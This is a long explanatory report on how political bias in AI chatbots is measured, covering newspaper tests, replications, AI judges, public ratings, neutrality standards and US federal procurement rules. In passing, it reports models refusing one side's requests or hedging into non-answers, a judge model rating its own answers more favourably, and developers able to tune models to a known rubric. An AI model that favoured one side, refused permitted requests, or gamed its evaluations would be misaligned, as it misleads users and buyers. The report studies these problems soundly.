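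The Washington Post tested these default answers in June 2026 by asking six models questions adapted from a study by Westwood and colleagues. It recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave purely left-leaning answers 12 times as often as purely right-leaning ones.

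These results depended heavily on the instructions given to the models. The Post had told them to write at most 30 words, in language suitable for ninth graders, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these instructions step by step. With all of them in place, the results were similar to the Post's. Without the word limit, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that were purely left-leaning fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions, to 34%.

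The essay's author then removed questions on fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's share fell to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8's share started at 38% in the replication and fell to 16.7%, 9.3% and then zero over the three steps.

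The Post's figure is still informative despite the replication. An agency that answers the public by text message might impose a similar word limit, and it would want to know that GPT-5.5 tends to leave out the conservative side when space is short. But the 80% applies to those instructions and questions, and a buyer planning to use the model for long briefings should expect quite different results.

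An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. In the replication, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers for any preference between the sides. By this measure 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least somewhat, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% leaned left. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence against the charge that these models hide conservative arguments than against the charge that they prefer liberal ones.

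An answer's wording can favour one side even when its arguments and conclusion don't. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about political counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. In one example, a model asked to criticise Christianity listed many harms caused by the religion. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed harms to extremist movements and particular governments.

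Their judge, GPT-5.5, scores each pair of answers for framing, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, and separately rates each answer's helpfulness. The researchers use both scores because a model could get a good framing score by hedging everything, or a good helpfulness score by adopting whatever slant the user asks for. The Post's test also included four of their models.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post | Framing score, Phan and colleagues (100% is fully consistent) | Helpfulness score, Phan and colleagues |
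|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are at opposite ends of the Post's ranking but almost level on framing, where Grok 4.3 does worst. An agency's choice between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could therefore depend on which test it uses. Both results could be right, because the Post's test covers which arguments a model volunteers, while the framing test covers how it words the arguments that users request.

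Phan and colleagues call the helpfulness score a measure of consistency, but they calculate it by averaging the ratings of individual answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. Anthropic's direct comparison of the two answers would distinguish these two models.

Developers can also train models to do well on a rubric. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 500 prompts for each of their two measures. The model's framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of every larger commercial model they tested. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the test, and results also improved on separate benchmarks, so the gains were not limited to one judge. Still, both judges used the same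 list of techniques. A developer that knows a buyer's rubric can probably raise its model's score quickly and cheaply.

### Pairs whose sides are not equivalent

Paired tests count a difference in quality between the two answers as bias, even when there is better evidence for one side. The LessWrong essay gives the example of tariffs, which ample evidence suggests tend to be harmful. Anthropic's judge looks for reputable statistics and expert testimony, so an accurate model may write a stronger case against tariffs than for them and fail the pair. It could pass by leaving out good evidence on one side or exaggerating weak evidence on the other, but either would make its answers less truthful.

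The wording of the requests can also make a pair unequal. Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's rubric to 11 models from five countries, with prompts in 16 languages on 14 topics. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60 to 75% of pairs passed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In uneven pairs, the judge rated the answer for the supporting side more helpful 11.5 times as often as the answer for the opposing side.

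On those three topics, supporters of the policies are usually on the left, so the result resembles the left lean in other studies. But part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the opposing requests are not always the conservative equivalent. Some templates produce a request for a report opposing gender equality, a position few conservatives would accept as theirs. Others produce a request for a report opposing climate change, which a model could easily take as a request to argue for cutting emissions.

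Whatever the reason, the models hedged more when arguing against something than when arguing for it in all 16 languages, by an average of 0.43 points on the five-point scale. The gap in English was about 1.6 times the average. Refusals cannot explain the whole pattern, because the four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics than on the rest.

The developers' own tests concentrate on US politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, though a model may not be equally biased in each. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages arguing for a topic, arguing against it and treating it neutrally, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic differences, and the choice of model for 12%.

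No language had a fixed lean that a tester could subtract. A language that brought the neutral text closer to the supporting side on one topic could have the opposite effect on another. The researchers cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of their translated phrases, and 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts within the same language and topic. Even so, a US agency that serves the public in Spanish should not rely on a test in English.

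A test can avoid unequal sides by inventing the facts. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 61 invented descriptions of violations of international law and gave each to a model twice, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. The model had to classify the act in law, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame. Each of the five could score up to three points, for a maximum of 15.

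Two long answers from a model always differ somewhat, even if the model has no political preference. Abboud and colleagues therefore included control pairs of fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and of real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. They subtracted the average score on these pairs from the average on pairs with a conflict or serious tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The difference is a better estimate of how much the politics of the two countries affects the answers than the conflict average alone.

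Across 5,600 pairs, all seven open models treated the conflict pairs less evenly than the controls, but subtracting the control scores changed how the models compared. Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-20B had similar scores on conflict pairs, at 4.96 and 4.53. On control pairs, Qwen scored about 2.85 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.75. Identity therefore added 2.11 points for Qwen but only 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, whose apparent bias was mostly general inconsistency.

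Control pairs do not show why a model treats countries differently. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of conflict pairs, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Without those pairs and the refusals, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies or a scenario's plausibility may explain some of the disparity. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model answered both sides helpfully. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions.

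Anthropic's test has no comparable control, so we can't tell how many of the failed pairs reflect political bias. A fictional version of the abortion debate would be hard to construct, but a tester could add pairs on harmless disputes, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. If a model failed 5% of those too, a 6% failure rate on political pairs would be much less worrying.

### Judges with a lean of their own

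An AI judge may share the political lean of the model it scores. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) checked three judges chosen for their different leanings: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from -100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing), the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of +15.5. They gave a clearly left-wing answer +50.1 and a clearly right-wing one -62.3.

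All three judges gave the balanced answer similar scores, so averaging them did not bring it to zero. The same judges scored the GPT model in the study at +29.1, which would be only about half as far from the centre if the true centre were +15.5. But one answer is too little evidence to justify that correction, and the people who wrote it may have misjudged the balance. Even without the correction, a buyer that used zero as the neutral point would be relying on the judges' idea of the centre.

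Taking the majority vote of several judges limits the influence of one unusual judge but cannot correct a lean that most of them share, so it helps more when the judges' errors differ. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used the majority vote of a Chinese, a European and an American model, none from a developer whose models were being tested. The Chinese judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, disagreed with the other two most often, and the judges agreed least on answers about Russia and Ukraine.

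Comparing judges can also show whether one favours its own answers or misreads its instructions. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than two other judges did. It also appeared to read the refusal scale backwards. The other two judges, from Google and OpenAI, barely favoured their own answers, but their pass rates for the same pairs still differed, at 85.9% and 97.2% respectively.

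The researchers examined 12 of the pairs on which these two judges disagreed and agreed with Google's judge on 11. OpenAI's judge had passed pairs in which both answers contained plenty of text, even if one rebutted the argument the user asked for. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. The results of these two judges differed most for Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

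Agreement rates, such as the 92% between Anthropic's two judges, can hide such differences because judges will often agree by chance when most pairs are even-handed. Two judges that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as moderate.

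Judges' rankings usually match more closely than their absolute scores. When Abboud and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second judge, GLM-4.7, the models ranked in nearly the same order, but their scores on conflict pairs rose by 1.52 to 2.17 points. If a buyer had rejected any model above 5 points, all seven would have passed with Claude as the judge and at least four would have failed with GLM-4.7. Anyone setting a pass mark therefore has to specify the judge, including its version and instructions.

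Abboud and colleagues also hid the country names from the judges to test whether the judges' own biases about those countries affected the scores. Claude's scores barely changed, which is good evidence that such biases did not affect them. This check is less useful for domestic politics, because a judge can recognise an argument for gun control without any names in it.

People can check whether a judge applies a rubric as careful readers would. Two annotators scored 50 of the Poli-Bias answer pairs without seeing the judges' results. On the half that the researchers chose at random, the annotators agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.81, and Claude agreed with them at 0.69. Across all 50, which included pairs chosen as especially contentious, the figures were 0.75 and 0.50. The judge was therefore least dependable on the contentious pairs, the kind most likely to lead to a dispute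 between a developer and a buyer. Amayuelas and colleagues have no equivalent human check on their even-handedness scores.

Such checks cannot show that the rubric is politically fair. Two annotators may agree about which answer contains more caveats, while a conservative and a progressive reader disagree about whether those caveats were justified.

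## Ratings by people and the choice of a neutral point

In two large American studies, members of the public, rather than an AI judge, rated models' political answers. Both studies found that most models lean left by default, and the more recent one also measured how close an answer can come to satisfying opposing sides equally. But human ratings are only one possible standard of neutrality, and an answer that meets one standard can fail another.

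### Slant as Democrats and Republicans see it

In a study published in May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. One question was whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level" (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of the answers without knowing which model had written them.

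Participants compared two answers at a time. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged the judgements into a slant score for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17, and participants saw a left slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -0.02, and participants saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on the other 21. If each judgement counts as -1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for no slant, a score of -0.17 means that "left" judgements outnumbered "right" ones by 17 percentage points.

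Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second largest, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased answers.

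The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could lead Republicans to see a left slant in a fair answer, but it cannot explain why Democrats mostly agreed with them about the direction, because it should lead Democrats to see a right slant.

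The May ranking of companies was out of date within a few months. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025, participants rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, as Hall reports in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats now saw a left slant in three of the five models shown.

The researchers also tested a prompt that told models to take a neutral stance. The answers then contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and participants found them less biased and of higher quality. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants saw its answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states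 remain divided. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that participants considered unslanted. This suggests that users do not simply want a model that agrees with them. However, readers may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it, which may explain part of the relationship.

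AI judges could not reproduce the human ratings. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutral answers when instructed to but could not assess bias as the participants did. This is another reason not to treat agreement between AI judges as evidence that people would agree with them. However, surveying thousands of people is expensive, and Hall says companies cannot afford to do it regularly.

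An answer can seem slanted and still be accurate. Westwood and colleagues chose questions that are mostly about values, and doubt that participants mistook plain facts for partisanship. But Hall acknowledges that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Grimmer has said it is too early to base regulation on such findings.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

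A slant score does not measure how good an answer is. Stray and colleagues therefore looked for the answer that people on both sides of an issue approve of about equally and as much as possible. They call this *maximum equal approval*.

Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval that one side gives to answer y to question x, and s₂(x, y) the average approval from the other side. Both run from 0 to 1. Some answers can be improved on for one side at no cost to the other. Removing all of those leaves a set P(x), known as the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one in that set with the smallest gap between the two sides:

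y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all answers y in P(x)

Suppose that supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage rate four answers, with these invented results:

- A one-sided case for the increase scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.40 with opponents.
- An answer that leans towards the increase scores 0.74 and 0.60.
- An answer that sets out both cases scores 0.70 and 0.68.
- A refusal scores 0.50 and 0.50.

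Both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases to the refusal, so the refusal is not on the frontier, even though it has no gap. The gaps for the other three responses are 0.40, 0.14 and 0.02, and the answer that presents both cases is chosen.

The formula can give an odd result when there are few answers to choose from. If the only options were a refusal that both sides rated 0.50 and a fuller answer that they rated 0.70 and 0.49, neither option would have the higher rating from both sides. The formula would choose the refusal because its two ratings are equal, even though one side rated the fuller answer 0.20 higher and the other rated it only 0.01 lower. Stray and colleagues expect that, in theory, small variations in wording would provide intermediate answers, and they got similar results in practice with two alternative formulas. Both alternatives would also choose the refusal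 in this example, so a buyer comparing a handful of vendors should look at the scores as well as the winner.

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. The researchers collected default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended without choosing between them. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, producing 208,152 ratings in total.

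The table shows average approval over all 20 issues. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0.50 to neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The last column shows how often each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
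| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative case (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal case (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

All the default answers except Grok's leaned liberal, GPT's by the widest margin. Judged only by the gap between the two sides' ratings, Grok would tie with the balanced answers, but on 19 issues in 20, another answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. A rule that only required equal treatment could therefore favour a model that both sides like less.

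The models' political lean varied by issue, which the averages do not show. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' default answers were more popular with conservatives. Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. People's views did not fit well on a single political axis either, and fit worst on labour unions and the death penalty. Stray and colleagues therefore defined the sides by participants' positions on each issue instead of by party.

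On average, each side rated balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers arguing its own case. The drop was much larger for conservatives on abortion (26%) and for liberals on moving police funding to social services (14%). Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

These results show that broad approval is possible, but not that any model achieves it unaided. The researchers had GPT-5.4 combine two finished arguments into each balanced answer, with a limit of 150 words. They also decided in advance that each issue had two sides. For issues with more, they suggest choosing sides according to how many people hold each view. If a tester chose five positions this way, any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population would be represented.

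Equal approval also gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities and note that a tester could weight approval by group size instead. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the imbalance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring either side would drive the other away from a shared source of information.

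### Why full neutrality is out of reach

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no procedure can make a model completely neutral. A moderate position between left and right is still political, and so is the commitment to tolerance behind neutrality. Saying nothing can help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because a tester cannot foresee all of an answer's effects or be certain of a developer's intentions.

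*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A developer might follow an impartial procedure and intend to favour nobody, yet produce a model whose answers persuade more people to move left than right. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible even for schools, because any education influences which ways of life attract people.

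The argument shows that every standard of neutrality includes some values, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. It does not follow that all answers are equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues accept this. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it.

Four of these concern single answers. A model can refuse, or it can avoid the question by offering related facts. It can present every reasonable view, which Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, or take a side and label its answer as biased. Refusing is clear and safe but unhelpful. Avoiding a question can still imply a position. If a user asks how much to spend on schools and the model gives the current figure, the user may take it as a recommendation. Presenting every view makes answers long and requires someone to decide which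 views are reasonable. Labeling a biased answer does not stop it from persuading people.

Three other approaches to neutrality apply to a model as a whole. Under uniform neutrality, the model treats all users and comparable topics alike. Under reflective neutrality, it mirrors each user's own politics. These two approaches conflict. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved right, which violated uniform neutrality but brought them closer to reflective neutrality. Under the third approach, the developer publishes the model's leanings so that users can allow for them.

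The last approximation is a market of models with different leanings, as with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that such a market does not yet exist, because most current models lean the same way. They rate all eight approximations on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on users' control.

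A tester who chooses an approximation still has to make judgements. When Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, they first decided which kinds of question should get a direct answer and which should get several views. GPT-4o presented multiple views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on 20.8%. The researchers wanted direct answers on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost marks for presenting several views 68.8% of the time. A tester with a different list of settled questions would have marked some of those answers correct.

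A tester can at least measure how well an answer covers the range of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two ratios. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. If the public holds five views on an issue and an answer presents three of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. Both ratios depend on whose views the tester counts. An answer with full coverage of American opinion could leave out views that are common in France.

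### Competing neutral points

Testers have at least seven neutral points to choose from. The simplest is the centre of a questionnaire, but its position depends on which statements the questionnaire includes.

Another possible neutral point is the midpoint between the main parties. To find it, Rozado identified 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use disproportionately and 1,000 that Republicans do, then measured how often models used each set. This method uses real political language instead of a test author's idea of the centre. But the midpoint moves whenever a party does. If Republicans turn against a policy they used to support, such as birthright citizenship, a model that has not changed will appear to have moved left.

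Averages around a midpoint can also mislead. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with US legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' apparently small overall lean was the net result of different leans on different topics. A model that is far left on immigration and far right on taxes could average out to the exact middle. Countries with many parties have no obvious midpoint. Researchers in Denmark instead used a candidate quiz from the 2022 general election to place chatbots among the parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

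A tester might instead use public opinion as the neutral point. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, describes a study that compared models' answers with the opinions of US demographic groups. The models often expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented others. By this standard, a model should not argue against a policy that most people favour. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in the Washington Post's test when they argued against the death penalty, which The Decoder notes most Americans have supported for decades. But a majority can be wrong, and majorities differ between countries. In much of the English-speaking world, even conservatives accept publicly funded healthcare, so an answer that reflects opinion across those countries may sound liberal to an American.

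Equal treatment of paired requests, the standard behind Anthropic's test, does not require a political centre. Equal approval does not require one either, but the tester must identify the opposing sides. Expert consensus is useful for judging what effects a policy would have, but not for deciding how much to value them.

Testers disagree about whether a good answer should decline to take a side. OpenAI's rubric penalises a model for stating political opinions as its own. Phan and colleagues trained their model with a judge that rewards a "genuine evaluative conclusion" and penalises avoiding a position. An answer that presents both cases without reaching a conclusion could therefore do well on OpenAI's rubric but lose marks from Phan and colleagues' judge. That judge also places each answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer, with 3 as balanced.

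Bias is also harder to measure when a model declines to answer, because there is no opinion to score. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) handle this by measuring the bias in a model's answers separately from its tendency not to answer.

### One answer, seven verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of neutral point matters. Suppose a country has a minimum wage of $10 an hour. The left-wing party wants $16, the right-wing party wants no change, and the typical voter wants $15. Most economists there think a wage of up to $14 would eliminate few jobs. A user asks what the minimum wage should be, and the model recommends $13 because it would raise pay without eliminating many jobs.

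| Neutral point | How a tester would apply it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a questionnaire | The model would agree that "the minimum wage should rise", which counts as a left-wing answer | Leans left |
| Midpoint between the parties | $13 is exactly halfway between $10 and $16 | Neutral |
| Public opinion | $13 is $2 less than the typical voter wants | Leans right |
| Equal treatment of paired requests | The model writes equally good essays for and against an increase | Neutral |
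| Equal approval | The answer scores 0.66 with supporters of an increase and 0.52 with opponents, while another answer scores 0.70 and 0.69 | Fails, leaning left |
| Expert consensus | The claim about jobs matches the research, which cannot settle what the wage should be | Accurate, but no verdict on the recommendation |
| Declining to take a side | The model recommends a figure | Fails, in neither direction |

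The same recommendation counts as left-wing, right-wing or neutral depending on the standard. Small changes within a standard can also change the rating. If the questionnaire's statement were "the minimum wage should rise to $16", the model would disagree and appear to lean right. The result for paired requests is based on two essays rather than on the recommendation.

The choice of measure also affects the results for real answers. In the LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test, 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers leaned left when the AI judges looked for any preference between the two sides. When they assessed each answer's overall position, including its evidence, framing and conclusion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that 15.8% were centre-left and 81.1% were even-handed. GPT-5.5's lean depended less on the measure, at 72.6% and 67.4% respectively.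 But only 10.5% of its answers took a solidly left-wing position, so a tester who counted only those would find a much weaker lean.

### When the parties disagree about a fact

The standards conflict more sharply when the dispute is about a fact. Suppose a user asks whether human activity has caused most of the recent global warming, in a country where one party accepts this and the other denies it. If the model says yes, its answer matches the scientific consensus, but it leans toward one party when measured from the midpoint between them. It also fails a rule that requires the model to decline, because it takes a side.

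Scoring answers by equal approval could favor a false answer. Suppose people who accept the science give the accurate answer 0.85 and people who reject it give it 0.40. A vague answer claiming that scientists are divided might get 0.62 and 0.60 from the same groups. Neither answer gets higher ratings from both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the vague one scores better because its two ratings are closer together.

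In discussing this risk, Stray and colleagues say they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the best-scoring answers towards the truth. They also argue that most political controversies involve values as well as facts. The first argument seems weakest when it is most needed, because people who sincerely believe something false will not object to an answer that leaves room for that belief. Stray and colleagues leave the effect on accuracy as a question for future research.

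An overly balanced answer from Gemini embarrassed Google in February 2024. A user asked whether Elon Musk's posting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that this was for each individual to decide. Hall cites the case to argue that a model should set out the competing views when evidence is mixed or values conflict, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

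This division is sensible, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled, a task Hall calls enormously difficult. Many questions also involve both evidence and values. Whether tariffs raise prices is mostly a question of evidence, while whether protecting an industry justifies higher prices is mostly one of values. A tester can score the two parts separately rather than combine them in a single "bias" score, checking the first against research and the second for fair treatment of each side.

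Public perception also matters in practice, even for an accurate model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that models are less able to correct misconceptions when people think the models are politically biased. Political leaders can create that impression by attacking a model, whether or not it is biased. Softening a fact to seem fair leaves the misconception uncorrected, but stating the fact plainly may not correct much either if half the public distrusts the model.

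### What the standards have in common

Measurement is still worthwhile despite these problems. Governments measure poverty although people disagree about whether it means lacking necessities or having much less than others, and many publish figures for both. *Embracing Contradiction* defends this approach for AI, arguing that inconsistent definitions of a value can still be useful. A buyer learns more from a set of scores, each with its neutral point stated, than from a single score with no stated neutral point.

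The standards also agree more often than the minimum wage example suggests. On questions about values, an answer that gives only the best case for each side should do well by most of the standards. The main exceptions are a standard that requires a conclusion and one that gives each view space in proportion to its popularity. Participants in Westwood and colleagues' study saw less slant in answers that gave the best case for each side, and those in Stray and colleagues' study approved of such answers about equally.

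A model that advocates for one party, left or right, would fail all seven standards. Such a model takes the party's side on issue after issue without being asked, repeats the party's factual errors, and writes good essays for it but poor ones for its opponents. It would be far from the centre of a questionnaire, from the midpoint between the parties and from public opinion. It would also fail the tests of paired requests and equal approval, contradict experts wherever the party does, and never decline to take a side.

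No single neutral point covers all the faults that most people would call bias, and narrower faults are easier to miss. If a model helps one party's campaign and refuses to help the other's, a paired test will detect it, but a questionnaire probably won't. If a model states facts differently to conservatives and liberals, a tester has to vary the user's stated politics to find out.

The standards differ most on models that lean only moderately, as most current models seem to. In Stray and colleagues' results, openly partisan answers had approval gaps of 0.26 and 0.28, while the models' default answers had gaps of 0.01 to 0.12. A buyer could reject a model whose answers resembled the partisan ones without settling what neutrality means. But to reject GPT for its gap of 0.12 and accept Claude with 0.06, the buyer would have to choose a neutral point and a pass mark, and defend both to people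 who prefer different ones.

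## The US federal rules on unbiased AI

Federal agencies must now decide whether the models they buy are politically neutral, but the main rules do not set a neutral point or a passing score. President Trump signed the first of these rules, Executive Order 14319, on 23 July 2025. OMB issued its memo to agencies that December, and GSA published three versions of its contract clause, 552.239-7001, between March and October 2026. The rules apply only to what the government buys, and the order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

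### The executive order

The order, as published in the Federal Register, lets agencies buy only models whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

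The neutrality principle sets standards for both the model and its developer. A model that leans left because of its raters' preferences is not a neutral tool, but its developer may not have intended the lean. An agency could therefore reject the model based on its answers or accept it based on the developer's lack of intent.

The order names only one ideology, DEI, as a dogma, and defines it broadly. The definition covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent them, and discriminating on the basis of either. It also covers incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

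The order gives three examples of the problem without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users requested pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

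People of any political view could call the first two incidents faults. Depicting a Viking as the wrong race is a factual error, and paired prompts would detect a refusal that depends on race. But both incidents involved images, and the principles apply to language models. The order leaves it to OMB to suggest when agencies should extend the principles to other kinds of AI.

The order's three examples are all faults that critics usually attribute to the left. That alone doesn't make the order one-sided, because its ban on partisan judgments also covers right-wing ones. Most models also lean left, so a buyer would naturally complain mostly about that side. But an official deciding a doubtful case has a list of left-wing concepts to look for and no such list for the right.

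The list can also conflict with truth-seeking. If a user asks why employers call back some job applicants less often than others with the same qualifications, an accurate answer might mention research on unconscious bias, which is one of the listed concepts. An agency need not treat every mention as a violation, because the list appears in the order's statement of purpose rather than in the principles themselves. But the list includes no guidance on how officials should distinguish a fair account of a concept from promotion of it.

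The order relies heavily on disclosure. OMB's guidance must let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The guidance must also avoid excessive detail, allow for technical limits and, where practicable, not require vendors to reveal model weights (the numbers that developers adjust in training).

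A system prompt is good evidence of what a developer told a model to do, and it could expose an instruction to favour one party. It is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves. A developer could disclose a prompt that consists of "be accurate and balanced" while the model's answers still favour one side because of its training. A developer's public description of a model's slant can also mislead. Gab advertises Arya as conservative, but its answers leaned left in the Washington Post's test. Evaluations are more informative than prompts, but the order accepts either as disclosure.

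Each agency head is responsible for judging whether vendors comply. If the agency ends a contract because the vendor still doesn't comply after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. The order creates no independent body to review the agency's judgment, and it states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

### The OMB memo

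The order gave OMB 120 days to write its guidance. OMB issued it three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04. The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The order still binds agencies as written, but an official who works only from the memo will find a ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" with no example of one.

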